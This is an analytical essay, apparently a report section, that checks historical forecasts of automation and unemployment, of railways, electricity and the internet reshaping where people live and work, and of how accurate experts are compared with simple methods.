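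Fear of mass unemployment returned in the late 1970s, when microprocessors reached factories and offices. *The Collapse of Work* (1979), by the British trade union leaders Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, is usually cited as predicting the loss of about five million British jobs within 25 years. British unemployment reached nearly 12 per cent in 1984, but a recession and high interest rates had closed many factories that had hardly been automated. By 2003, Britain had about three million more people in work than in 1979.

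The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin used a more careful method in the mid-1980s. They divided the American economy into industries and estimated how many workers of each kind an industry needed to produce a unit of output:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (output × workers of that kind per unit of output)

They then changed the labour requirements to reflect the spread of computers and robots. In their fastest scenario, the United States would need over 20 million fewer workers in 2000 than it would have needed to make the same goods with older methods. This figure compared two ways of making a fixed quantity of goods. It was not a forecast of 20 million unemployed, because it did not estimate how much more people would buy once goods became cheaper.

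Their occupational forecasts are easier to check. *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (Forester, 1992) collected other forecasts from the same period and earlier. The table compares some of them with what happened. Statisticians redefined several occupations in 1983, so differences of a percentage point or two in the shares mean little.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional and technical workers, share of US jobs in 2000 (Leontief and Duchin) | about 20% | about 19% |
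| Clerical workers, share of US jobs in 2000 (Leontief and Duchin) | about 11% | about 14% |
| Managers, share of US jobs in 2000 (Leontief and Duchin) | about 7% | about 15% |
| British jobs over about 25 years (Jenkins and Sherman) | 5 million fewer | 3 million more |
| Industrial robots in the US in 1990 (industry analysts) | 250,000 or more | 37,000 |
| US working week in 1985 (1960s forecast in a Senate report) | 22 hours | about 35 hours |

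Leontief and Duchin were nearly right about professionals and correctly predicted the direction of change for clerks, but they made the same mistake about managers as Leavitt and Whisler. All four thought of management largely as processing information, which computers do cheaply. They gave less weight to supervising, persuading and dealing with the unexpected, the tasks in which Simon had thought people would keep their advantage over computers.

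Others doubted that offices would lose many jobs. Hunt and Hunt, economists who reviewed the evidence for a federal commission in the 1980s, found "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline in clerical jobs. They also warned planners not to rely on long-term forecasts. Clerical jobs kept increasing for more than a decade, though more slowly than other jobs, and then declined.

Forester explained the failure of the mass unemployment forecasts differently from Solow. He attributed it mainly to firms introducing computers much more slowly and messily than anyone expected. If he was right, the forecasts may have been wrong only about the timing.

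### How official job projections have scored

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for hundreds of occupations, mostly for students and career advisers. Forecasts of this kind have sometimes been very accurate. In the early 1960s, according to Time's *Jobs for Tomorrow*, government and private studies predicted that white-collar jobs would rise from 43 per cent of the labour force in 1960 to more than half by 1980, and the share reached 52 per cent.

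The Bureau's projections for the 1980s were much less accurate. This table, from Bishop and Carter, compares the growth the Bureau projected in 1981 for 1978–90 with actual growth for 1978–89.

| Occupation | Projected growth | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | 20% | 57% |
| Professionals | 25% | 42% |
| Sales workers | 26% | 37% |
| Clerical workers | 24% | 18% |
| Machine operators | 14% | −10% |
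| Labourers | 17% | −4% |
| All workers | 22.5% | 22.1% |

The projected total almost matches the outcome partly because Bishop and Carter chose, from several versions the Bureau had published, the one whose total came closest. The Bureau expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to supply 28 per cent of employment growth, but they supplied 52 per cent. It expected jobs for machine operators, labourers, farm labourers and service workers to supply 34 per cent, but they supplied only 9 per cent.

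Bishop and Carter blame the method. The Bureau projected employment in each industry and then usually assumed that the industry would keep the same mix of occupations, because it had too little survey data to measure trends in the mix. They tried simple extrapolation instead, continuing each occupation's past growth as a share of employment:

share in 1989 = share in 1980 × (share in 1980 ÷ share in 1972)^(9/8)

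Bishop and Carter's extrapolation had an average error of 6.5 percentage points of growth across the twelve main occupational groups, compared with 13.3 for the Bureau. Simply assuming that every occupation would grow at the same rate gave an error of 13.6, so the Bureau's detailed work had barely improved its accuracy. Bishop and Carter already knew the outcome when they chose their method, which makes the method look better. Extrapolation also failed to predict the slowdown in clerical job growth, because businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980 and their effect did not yet show in the trend.

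More recent projections were only slightly more accurate than assuming that every occupational group would grow. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, its projections for 2014–24 correctly identified whether a major occupational group would grow or shrink in 19 of 22 cases (86 per cent). Eighteen of the groups grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 per cent of the time.

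The Bureau also compares its projections with a rule that keeps each occupation's share of employment unchanged. For detailed occupations, its errors totalled 19.6 percentage points of employment, 7 per cent less than the rule's 21.1. It did well on production and office jobs, whose shares of employment fell. It did slightly worse than the rule on managers, whose growth it again underestimated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) found that its industry projections for 2006–16 were more accurate than a simple rule in only eight of sixteen sectors.

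Total employment was also hard to predict. The Bureau's projection for 2016, made before the financial crisis of 2008, was too high. For 2024 it projected growth of 6.5 per cent over ten years, but employment grew by 12.9 per cent. These errors came mostly from recessions and recoveries and had little to do with machines.

The slow pace of occupational change helps forecasters somewhat. Deming and colleagues found that Americans moved between kinds of work faster at the end of the nineteenth century than in any decade of the computer era. Slow change also gives workers in a shrinking occupation time to move or retire. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and found that those in declining occupations lost, on average, no more than about 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings. Some of them may have lost much more, and Swedish workers have more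 protection than most.

### Would the economists' reasons hold for any technology?

Economists who expected employment to hold up were right, but they relied on several arguments, and some are more general than others.

Solow's argument about demand applies to any technology that raises output. When machines make goods more cheaply, someone's income rises, and a government can make up for weak spending. The argument shows that people will buy what the economy can produce, but not that employers will need people to produce it.

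Employers have so far continued to need workers, partly because new kinds of work kept appearing. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares jobs under titles that the US census added in its 2000 and 2018 lists with losses in occupations that shrank between 1990 and 2018. The new titles covered the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time jobs, while the shrinking occupations lost 11.1 million. If losses are instead measured against the jobs each occupation would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment, they come to 29.6 million, slightly less than the new work. Neither figure isolates the effect of automation. The comparison helps explain why pessimists sounded convincing, since people in 1990 could list the jobs that computers threatened but not the titles that would later be added.

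Under the more general principle of comparative advantage, people would remain relatively best at something even if machines did everything better. But the principle does not guarantee them a decent wage. In another of Simon's examples, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, so the executives handle the grievances. If an hour of computer time costs $100, no company will pay an executive more than $10 an hour for that work, and if the price falls to $10, no company will pay more than $1. People keep good wages under this principle only while machines are expensive, scarce or unable to do some of the work.

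Past machines left people well-paid work mainly because there was a great deal the machines could not do. Levy and Murnane make this point when they blame the 1964 committee's mistake on its belief that computers would soon process every kind of information. Langlois thought machines would remain specialized even if AI succeeded, because it is usually cheaper to simplify a task for a narrow machine than to build a flexible one. AI models that can write software, answer letters and keep accounts weaken that argument, at least for office work.

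Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors replaced in production, at first partly and then completely. Horses had remained in use through the railway age because trains could not deliver goods to the door. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own machines and vote for governments that redistribute income, but only the first of these helps them keep their jobs.

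## Predictions of where people would live and how industry would be organised

Forecasters predicted that railways, then electricity, then the internet would spread economic activity out to poor regions, villages, homes and small firms. Novelists, journalists and political writers made the boldest predictions, though some engineers and economists agreed with them.

They were usually right that the technology removed an obstacle. But cheaper transport or communication also lets a producer in one place serve customers farther away. Suppose a brewer in a city sells 100 barrels a week in a small town, and a second brewery there would add £50 a week to his costs. A single brewery is cheaper when

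cost of a second brewery > barrels sold in the town × cost of carrying each barrel

Suppose a city brewer sells 100 barrels a week in a town, where running a second brewery would cost more than £20 a week but less than £100. Sending the beer by cart costs £1 a barrel, or £100 a week, so he builds the second brewery. When a railway cuts this to £0.20 a barrel, or £20 a week, he closes it and supplies the town from the city. Beer becomes cheaper in the town, but its brewery workers lose their jobs. In 1991 Paul Krugman built a theory of industrial location around this trade-off between transport costs and the cost of running an extra plant. Once transport costs almost nothing, low rents and wages can draw production out of the city again, so whether cheaper transport concentrates industry or spreads it out depends on how far transport costs have already fallen.

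### Railways in Germany and India

The economist Friedrich List, forced into exile from Württemberg, emigrated to America in 1825. He found coal in Pennsylvania and promoted a 22-mile railway to carry it to a canal. In letters home from 1827 onwards, he argued that railways and manufacturing would strengthen each other and that neither could develop fully alone. According to Niedermüller's admiring 1879 article, *Die Leipzig-Dresdner Eisenbahn, ein Werk Friedrich List's*, other Germans saw railways as at most a cheaper way to move goods and dismissed List's predictions as fantasies.

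In 1833 List published a plan for a Saxon railway network that would grow into a German one, starting with a line from Leipzig to Dresden, which opened in 1839. The German states never adopted his whole plan, but they built railways faster than many of their neighbours, partly because of his campaigning. He was too pessimistic when he warned that if an unprofitable line between Linz and Budweis, in the Austrian Empire, came first, it would put an end to railways in Germany for a quarter of a century. That line did come first, in 1832, but Germany's first steam railway opened three years later.

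Industry developed much as List expected. German railways bought most of their early locomotives abroad, but by the 1850s German workshops were making nearly all the new ones. Erik Hornung compared about 1,000 Prussian towns between 1840 and 1871 and found that towns with a station grew faster, by roughly one to two percentage points a year.

In *Das deutsche Eisenbahnsystem als Mittel zu Vervollkommnung der deutschen Industrie* (1841), List paid special attention to his home state, Württemberg. Sebastian Braun and Richard Franke later studied Württemberg's parishes and found that railways helped parishes that were already large and industrial much more than the rest. Railways therefore helped to industrialise Germany, as List had predicted, but also widened the gaps between places within it.

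In *The Future Results of British Rule in India* (1853), published the year India's first passenger line opened, Karl Marx predicted that the railway would become "the forerunner of modern industry" there. He thought British manufacturers wanted railways only to get cotton and other raw materials cheaply, but that a country with iron and coal could not run a large network without workshops to maintain it, and machinery would spread from these to other industries. He expected modern industry to then dissolve the hereditary division of labour on which caste rested. He also expected better irrigation, fewer local famines and an eight-day journey from England.

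The evidence is best on trade and farming. *Railroads of the Raj* (Donaldson, 2018) uses colonial records from 235 districts to compare farm incomes before and after the railway arrived. Bullocks had carried goods at most 30 kilometres a day, and trains could carry them 600. A district's real agricultural income rose by 16 per cent when it joined the network, and cheaper trade accounted for about half of the gain. Planners might have chosen districts that were about to prosper anyway, so Donaldson also tested more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that the government had surveyed but never built, and found no apparent effect on incomes along them.

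Marx had cited evidence that grain cost roughly nine times as much in famine-stricken Poona as in Khandesh, because the roads between them were impassable. Railways narrowed such gaps. Robin Burgess and Donaldson found that failed rains caused far fewer deaths in districts with a railway, although terrible famines continued until about 1900.

Marx's main prediction failed for at least a century. Factories produced only 1.6 per cent of India's GDP in 1900, according to Donaldson, and about 70 per cent of Indian workers worked in farming in both 1901 and 1951. British companies supplied most of the locomotives, while Indian workshops built only about 700 before independence. The share of farmland under irrigation rose from 12 per cent in 1885 to 19 per cent in 1930. Caste has also survived, and only about one Indian marriage in twenty was between people of different castes in 2011.

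The same mechanism worked in Germany because German governments wanted their own engineering industry and German firms could win the orders, whereas India's rulers bought from Britain. Marx partly allowed for this. He wrote that Indians would not benefit fully from industry until they threw off British rule or British workers took power in Britain, but he expected industry to come regardless. Monthly Review (1984) says that most of his hopes for India were disappointed and that he later gave up most of these views. In 1881 he wrote that Indians were paying dividends on railways that were useless to them.

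### Electricity and the village factory

Steam-powered factories gathered where coal was cheap. In 1882 the French engineer Marcel Deprez sent electric power along about 35 miles of telegraph wire to an exhibition in Munich. In *Letter to Eduard Bernstein, February 27, 1883*, Friedrich Engels wrote that sending electricity over long distances freed industry "from virtually all local limitations". He thought it might benefit towns at first, but would eventually do more than anything else to remove the division between town and country. He also expected it to help put the forces of production beyond the control of their owners. Illner (2022), in *Friedrich Engels and Electricity*, links Engels's interest in electricity to his hopes for a political revolution.

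Engels was right about long-distance transmission, but too early. He thought Deprez had lost comparatively little energy, but Deprez had lost most of it. By 1891 engineers could send power about 110 miles to Frankfurt and lose only around a quarter. Engels gave no date for his forecast about town and country, only "in the end", so it can never be clearly wrong.

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin developed the idea in more detail in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1899). He had collected examples of small industries that survived beside large factories, and he expected electric motors to help such industries combine with farming in the villages. He correctly predicted that industry would spread from Britain to other nations, but his prediction about villages was much less accurate.

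American engineers and officials took up the same hope. In 1925 a board led by the engineer Morris Cooke published a report on "Giant Power" for Pennsylvania's governor, Gifford Pinchot. It proposed huge generating stations at the coal mines, with high-voltage lines to carry cheap electricity to farms and small towns. Pinchot thought steam had concentrated industry and weakened country life, and that electricity might reverse both. The legislature rejected the plan, so it was never tested in Pennsylvania.

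Henry Ford tested the idea himself. From about 1920 his company opened some twenty small factories in Michigan villages, most of them water-powered, where farmers could make valves, lamps and other car parts. The village factories together employed a few thousand people, while his River Rouge works near Detroit employed around 100,000 at its peak. They also depended on the Rouge, which assembled their parts. After Ford died in 1947, the company closed or sold most of them. Brunel and Moore's colleagues had helped to make their own predictions come true, but Ford did not manage this even though he controlled a giant company.

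Electricity did spread industry out over shorter distances. Once electric motors replaced line shafts, manufacturers preferred single-storey buildings, which needed more land than was available in city centres. Trucks brought in materials and cars brought in workers, so factories moved to the edges of cities. By 2000, half of all Americans lived in suburbs, up from less than a quarter in 1950.

The industrial regions changed much less. Krugman pointed out that the belt from New England to the Midwest had 74 per cent of American manufacturing jobs at the start of the twentieth century and still had 64 per cent in 1957, long after nearly every factory had electricity. Manufacturers later moved many factories to the South for cheaper labour, and used the new highways.

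Electric power also failed to keep people in the countryside. About one American farm in ten had mains electricity in the mid-1930s and about nine in ten had it by the early 1950s, yet the farm population halved between 1935 and 1960. Electric pumps and milking machines saved labour, as tractors did. Engels, Kropotkin and Pinchot saw that the need for power kept factories in certain places, and assumed they would leave once it was available everywhere. But if power costs the same everywhere, manufacturers have no reason to choose a village for its power either, and their choice depends on suppliers, customers and skilled workers.

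### Wells on the size of cities

In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, H. G. Wells (1902) gave the most careful argument for dispersal. He was a novelist with a scientific education, and his earlier fiction had imagined a gigantic, roofed London. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, and he had assumed that it would do so again, which would have taken it from 6.5 million in 1901 to about 45 million in 2000. He now explained why he had changed his mind, looking instead at what limited a city's growth.

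He began with the countryside. English market towns stood about eight miles apart because a farmer had to get to market, do his business and return in daylight. Cities had a similar limit, since hardly anyone would travel for more than an hour each way to work. The size of a city therefore depended on

radius = speed of travel × 1 hour

area = 3.14 × radius²

Unlike the investors who had expected British railways to live on journeys between great cities, Wells concentrated on the short trips that people make every day. His figures give these limits:

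| How people travel | Radius in miles | Area in square miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On foot | 4 | 50 |
| By horse | 8 | 200 |
| By cheap suburban transport at 30 miles an hour | 30 | 2,800 |
| By the fastest transport of 2000, for the better off | 100 | 31,000 |

Wells expected the distinction between town and country to vanish and most of Great Britain to become one leafy "urban region". Forty million people spread across the largest area he considered would live at a density of about 1,300 per square mile, compared with 80,000 if four million lived within walking distance of the centre.

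He also explained why railways had so far concentrated people in cities instead. At first they had carried trade between cities, which drew people in, while most of the new residents still had to walk to work. Only suburban lines let the city spread. The same invention could concentrate people for fifty years and then disperse them, so a forecaster who extended the early trend would miss the reversal.

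Much of this proved right. Inner London's population roughly halved between 1911 and the 1980s as people moved outwards. Few commuters travel for more than an hour each way. In 2000 about 8 per cent of American workers did, and the average journey took about 25 minutes. Thirty miles is a fair limit for ordinary commuting into a large city, but 100 miles was much too far. Wells also did not foresee how governments would intervene. Britain's planning laws put a green belt around London, and only about a tenth of England is urban land.

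Wells listed the things that keep people in cities, including shops, schools, doctors, theatres and the pleasure of being in a crowd, and judged which of them better transport would weaken. He thought the centre would survive as a bazaar with moving pavements. His list consisted almost entirely of things that people consume. He believed that a businessman with a telephone could do at home "everything that once demanded a personal encounter", and he gave book publishing as an example of a trade that could leave London.

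Wells left out the reasons why firms in one trade gather in one place. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the time, had explained in his *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, that such firms find skilled workers and specialised suppliers nearby and learn from one another. He added that cheaper freight tends to concentrate an industry, while people's greater readiness to move can bring craftsmen closer to their customers, but he did not predict which effect would be stronger.

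Other journalists consulted experts who were sometimes even more confident about dispersal than Wells. In December 1900 John Elfreth Watkins published 28 predictions for 2000 in the *Ladies' Home Journal*. According to Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies' Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* (2013), he claimed to have consulted "the most learned and conservative minds in America". One prediction was that city houses would practically disappear and building in blocks would be illegal. The prediction was wrong, since houses in blocks are still legal and common. Mental Floss also calls it plainly wrong, but on the grounds that America was becoming more urban, which is a poor reason because official figures count most suburbs as urban.

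### How lenient was Wells's score?

In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations*. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports his finding that about 80 per cent were at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". The article gives no rule for deciding what counts as partly right, and the rule makes a great difference. These are seven of Wells's predictions about transport and cities:

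| Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Homes will spread far beyond the old city | Correct, above all in America |
| Thousands of miles of motor roads in America and Germany by 1910 | Built mostly from the 1930s onwards |
| New York will probably reach 40 million people | About 19 million in 2007 |
| London will go well over 20 million | About 7 million in 2001, or roughly 12 million with its commuter towns |
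| The Post Office will deliver nearly everything a household needs within 50 years | Home shopping on this scale came with the internet |
| Publishers are likely to move out of London | Most large ones stayed |
| Flying will probably never seriously change transport | Airlines carry most long-distance travellers |

Five of the seven predictions were at least partly right about the direction of change, but only the first was also roughly right about the number or date. Seven examples cannot replace Crabtree's full list, but they show how a forecaster could score 80 per cent with figures that were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

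The Wilson Quarterly is generous in its own examples as well. It credits Wells with recognising the aeroplane's future in a footnote, but in that footnote he doubted that flying would ever matter much for transport. It also credits him with foreseeing the continuous urban region between Boston and Washington, whereas he wrote that the country from Washington to Albany would be within reach of people working in New York or Philadelphia. That whole corridor now has more than 40 million people, so even his population forecast can look right if the scorer draws the boundary widely enough.

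Luu used a much stricter standard and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent for their predictions. Because the standards were so different, the scores can't show that Wells was ten times better.

Wells admitted that he had no data to calculate the final size of any city. He worked out an area by reasoning about travel, but he guessed the populations. His guesses were still better than the extrapolation he had rejected, which gave London more than six times its actual population in 2001.

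He also misjudged who would travel to work. His typical household had one earner and a wife who wanted a home in the country, and The Wilson Quarterly notes that he apparently never imagined women taking jobs in nearly the same numbers as men. A couple with two careers needs two suitable jobs within an hour of one home, and these are easier to find in a big city. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found that, among American couples in which both partners had degrees, the share living in large metropolitan areas rose from 32 per cent in 1940 to 50 per cent in 1990. Later researchers attributed more of this rise to educated single people moving to big cities and meeting there.

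### The death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist and economist at *The Economist*, made similar predictions in *The Death of Distance* (1997). She argued that the cost of a telephone call was falling so fast that distance would soon hardly affect it. She expected that location would no longer be decisive in most business decisions, that work done on screens would move anywhere in the world, and that more people would work from home. City centres would become places for entertainment and culture instead of office work, much like Wells's bazaar.

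She was right about the price of communication, and companies did move call centres and programming to India. But wages within rich countries moved in the opposite direction to her prediction. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein compared American counties between 1995 and 2000 and found that businesses' use of advanced internet technology was associated with faster wage growth only in the roughly 6 per cent of counties whose populations were already large, rich and well educated. Graduates continued to earn more in big cities, but less educated workers lost much of the extra pay they had once earned there.

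Distance also continued to limit trade in goods. Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head collected 1,467 estimates of its effect from 103 papers. On average, countries twice as far apart traded

2^(−0.9) ≈ 0.54

times as much, other things being equal, and the effect was no weaker in the late twentieth century than before 1950. Part of the reason is that cheap telephone calls do not reduce the cost of shipping, and neither removes differences in language, law and taste. But a study of eBay found that distance reduced trade about 65 per cent less there than in ordinary commerce. Online markets had weakened the effect without ending it.

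Working from home grew slowly until the pandemic of 2020. By 2023 it accounted for more than a quarter of paid working days in the United States, up from around 6 per cent in 2019. Wells and Cairncross had both predicted this change, Wells more than a century before it happened. Most people who moved house as a result went from the centre of a city to its suburbs, not to distant regions. They still had to visit the office on some days, so Wells's one-hour limit on the journey to work still applied.

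### Middlemen and small firms

In 1995 Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted "friction-free capitalism", in which buyers and sellers would find each other online and middlemen would add little. Three years later the management scholars Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher suggested that temporary networks of freelancers could take over much of the work of large companies. They reasoned that companies exist partly because finding and coordinating outside suppliers is expensive, and that the internet was making this cheap.

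Cheaper communication also makes it easier to run a very large company. A retailer can track stock in thousands of shops, and a website can serve another million customers at little extra cost. To predict whether firms will shrink or grow, a forecaster has to judge whether the cost of dealing with outsiders will fall more than the cost of managing the firm's own staff. Those who expected small firms to prevail had usually considered only the cost of dealing with outsiders.

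David Autor and colleagues measured how much of each American industry's sales went to its four largest firms. In retail industries the average share rose from about 15 per cent in 1982 to about 30 per cent in 2012, and it also rose in most other parts of the economy. Chains such as Walmart started this trend in retailing before the internet. The share of American employees at firms with fewer than 500 people fell from about 54 per cent in 1990 to about 47 per cent in 2016.

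Cairncross was more careful in her predictions about firms than about places. She predicted both more small companies and more giants, because networks and famous brands would gain from a wider market. Her forecast was more accurate than those of Gates or of Malone and Laubacher.

Some middlemen did suffer. The number of American travel agents fell by roughly half between 2000 and the mid-2010s as travellers booked for themselves, mostly through websites such as Expedia and Booking.com, which are also travel agents. Independent sellers, many of them small firms, now supply more than half of the items sold on Amazon. They can reach customers across a whole country, as the optimists of the 1990s expected, but they pay fees to Amazon, a very large middleman, to do so.

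## Experts compared with non-experts in studies that score many old forecasts

Because of survivorship bias, famous cases such as Bell's letter about the telephone and Lardner's calculations about steamships are a poor guide to how often experts are right. A few researchers have instead gathered large sets of old forecasts and scored every one they could check. Most of these studies compared subjects or methods, or scored one kind of forecaster. Few compared experts directly with non-experts, so the studies provide less direct evidence on that comparison than people who cite them often suggest.

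### Expertise in the technology

The most direct comparison is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which examined predictions that Americans made in those years. It found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the technology being predicted was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

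Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects, which combine several judgements, were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. His scoring was somewhat generous, since a prediction still "in the process" of coming true can fail. His result on specific expertise seems to contradict Pool, who thought the telephone's developers had forecast best, but Pool studied only one technology, and it had succeeded.

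Specialists may lose some of their advantage by being too optimistic about their own field. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, describes Gunther Tichy's analysis of two large expert surveys, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998). Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. The review also cites research in which more expertise improved accuracy, so the question is still open.

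Experts who understand a technology's science can also know little about its market. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* publishes lists of ten technologies that it expects will soon have a "profound impact on the economy". Its editors choose them after consulting leading experts. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies on the 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists. He left out seven whose names were too vague to match to a market. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had sales below $100 million. Eight technologies missing from the lists also passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

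Funk blames an exaggerated belief that new industries grow out of scientific research. The magazine's descriptions featured university researchers, while companies such as Apple, Amazon and Facebook introduced most of the technologies it missed. But he chose the eight misses after they had succeeded, and had no other list from 2001 with which to check whether anyone else had done better. His verdict also depends on when he looked, because natural language processing, which was on the 2001 list, had sales of only $1–5 billion then but has since given rise to AI chatbots.

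### Why forecasts about computing did better

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel scored the list for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but no more than 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and defence.

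Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes Albright's scoring method. Eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

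Albright wondered whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. The computing forecasts may also have been easier. American companies were already buying thousands of computers a year when Kahn and Wiener predicted that business would use them everywhere. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was, so there is no baseline for judging either the 80 per cent or the 45 per cent.

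A correct forecast of how widely computers would spread was little help in predicting their economic effect. Computers were common in American offices by 1987, when Solow saw no effect from them in the productivity statistics.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. They would also accept even bets, "give or take a factor of five", on a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they considered everything on the first list more than 83 per cent likely.

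The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments use, shows how much such confidence costs. In its original form it adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item 90 per cent, and 45 per cent came true, their average would have been

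0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 1.62 = 0.90

Someone who knew nothing could have scored 0.50 by answering 50 per cent every time. Anyone who acted on the stated confidence would have done worse than by tossing a coin, although a hit rate of 45 per cent may be respectable for bold forecasts.

### Forecasts about the economy

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts on several subjects, which allows a comparison between technology and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations reports, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. She found 761 specific enough to check, and her team determined the outcomes of 435.

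A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded.

The table gives her main counts. The last column is a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. With hit rate p, n forecasts and z = 1.96, the interval (Wilson's formula) is

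[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Subject or method | Successes | Hit rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% | 12–28% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% | 29–45% |
| Population | 56 of 135 | 41% | 34–50% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 37–58% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 26–57% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 29–47% |
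| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 23–38% |
| Expert panels | 10 of 61 | 16% | 9–28% |

Forecasts about the economy succeeded half as often as forecasts about technology, and the two intervals do not overlap. Mullins suggests that the methods may be partly to blame, since 53 per cent of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, 37 per cent from models and only 10 per cent from quantitative methods. But if each method had done as well on the economy as it did overall, the economic forecasts would have had a hit rate of about

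0.53 × 30% + 0.37 × 38% + 0.10 × 48% ≈ 35%

They managed 19 per cent, so the choice of method explains little of the gap. The economy seems to have been harder to predict with any of these methods.

The intervals are too narrow, however, because they were calculated as if every forecast were independent. The 91 economic forecasts came from only eight documents, and one wrong assumption about growth can make many forecasts in the same document wrong. Most of the forecasts were also about the economy in general, such as one that world output would grow by 3.5 per cent a year in the 1990s. They show how hard it is to predict growth decades ahead, but not how well anyone predicted a particular technology's effect on it.

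Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, but her numbers do not support this for expert panels. Her guesser picks a forecast length at random between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The average length is 18.5 years, so the guesser's chance of success is

(1 + 2 × 0.3 × 18.5) ÷ 59 = 12.1 ÷ 59 ≈ 21%

The panels' 16 per cent is lower than that. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than a guess, found that none was, and concluded that all were better than a guess. Her baseline is a little too low. The real forecasts were all for ten years or more, and if the guesser's lengths ran from 10 to 36 years, with an average of 23, the same calculation would give 25 per cent.

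### One report from 1964

Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from one document, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote in 1964 for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The gap between trend analysis, at 48 per cent, and expert panels, at 16 per cent, therefore shows mainly that this one exercise did badly, although people often cite it as evidence against asking experts.

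Under the other methods, accuracy varied widely between documents. Of the forecasts based on quantitative trends, 68 per cent were right in NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 43 per cent in a United Nations study of urban and rural population, and 20 per cent in a study of agriculture by the UN's food organisation. If Mullins had picked only the agriculture study, trend analysis would have looked about as bad as expert opinion.

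Some of the RAND forecasts scored as failures may also have been misread. The panel predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, but the bazooka had appeared in 1942. It also predicted general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against individual diseases had existed for decades. The panel presumably knew about bazookas and vaccines in 1964 and meant something more advanced. Mullins's researchers suspected this, but still had to decide what to count.

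An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Mullins's company carried out for the US Department of Defense, used a different sample of about 300 technology forecasts. Quantitative methods were again the most accurate. But experts predicted the largest number of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

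Mullins's data do not support the first half of this conclusion. After she removed a few extreme cases, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (about a third) described events that had happened by the time of her study, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts from quantitative trend analysis (two-thirds). Nearly all of her expert forecasts came from RAND, so her data do not refute the earlier finding, but they are a reason not to treat it as settled.

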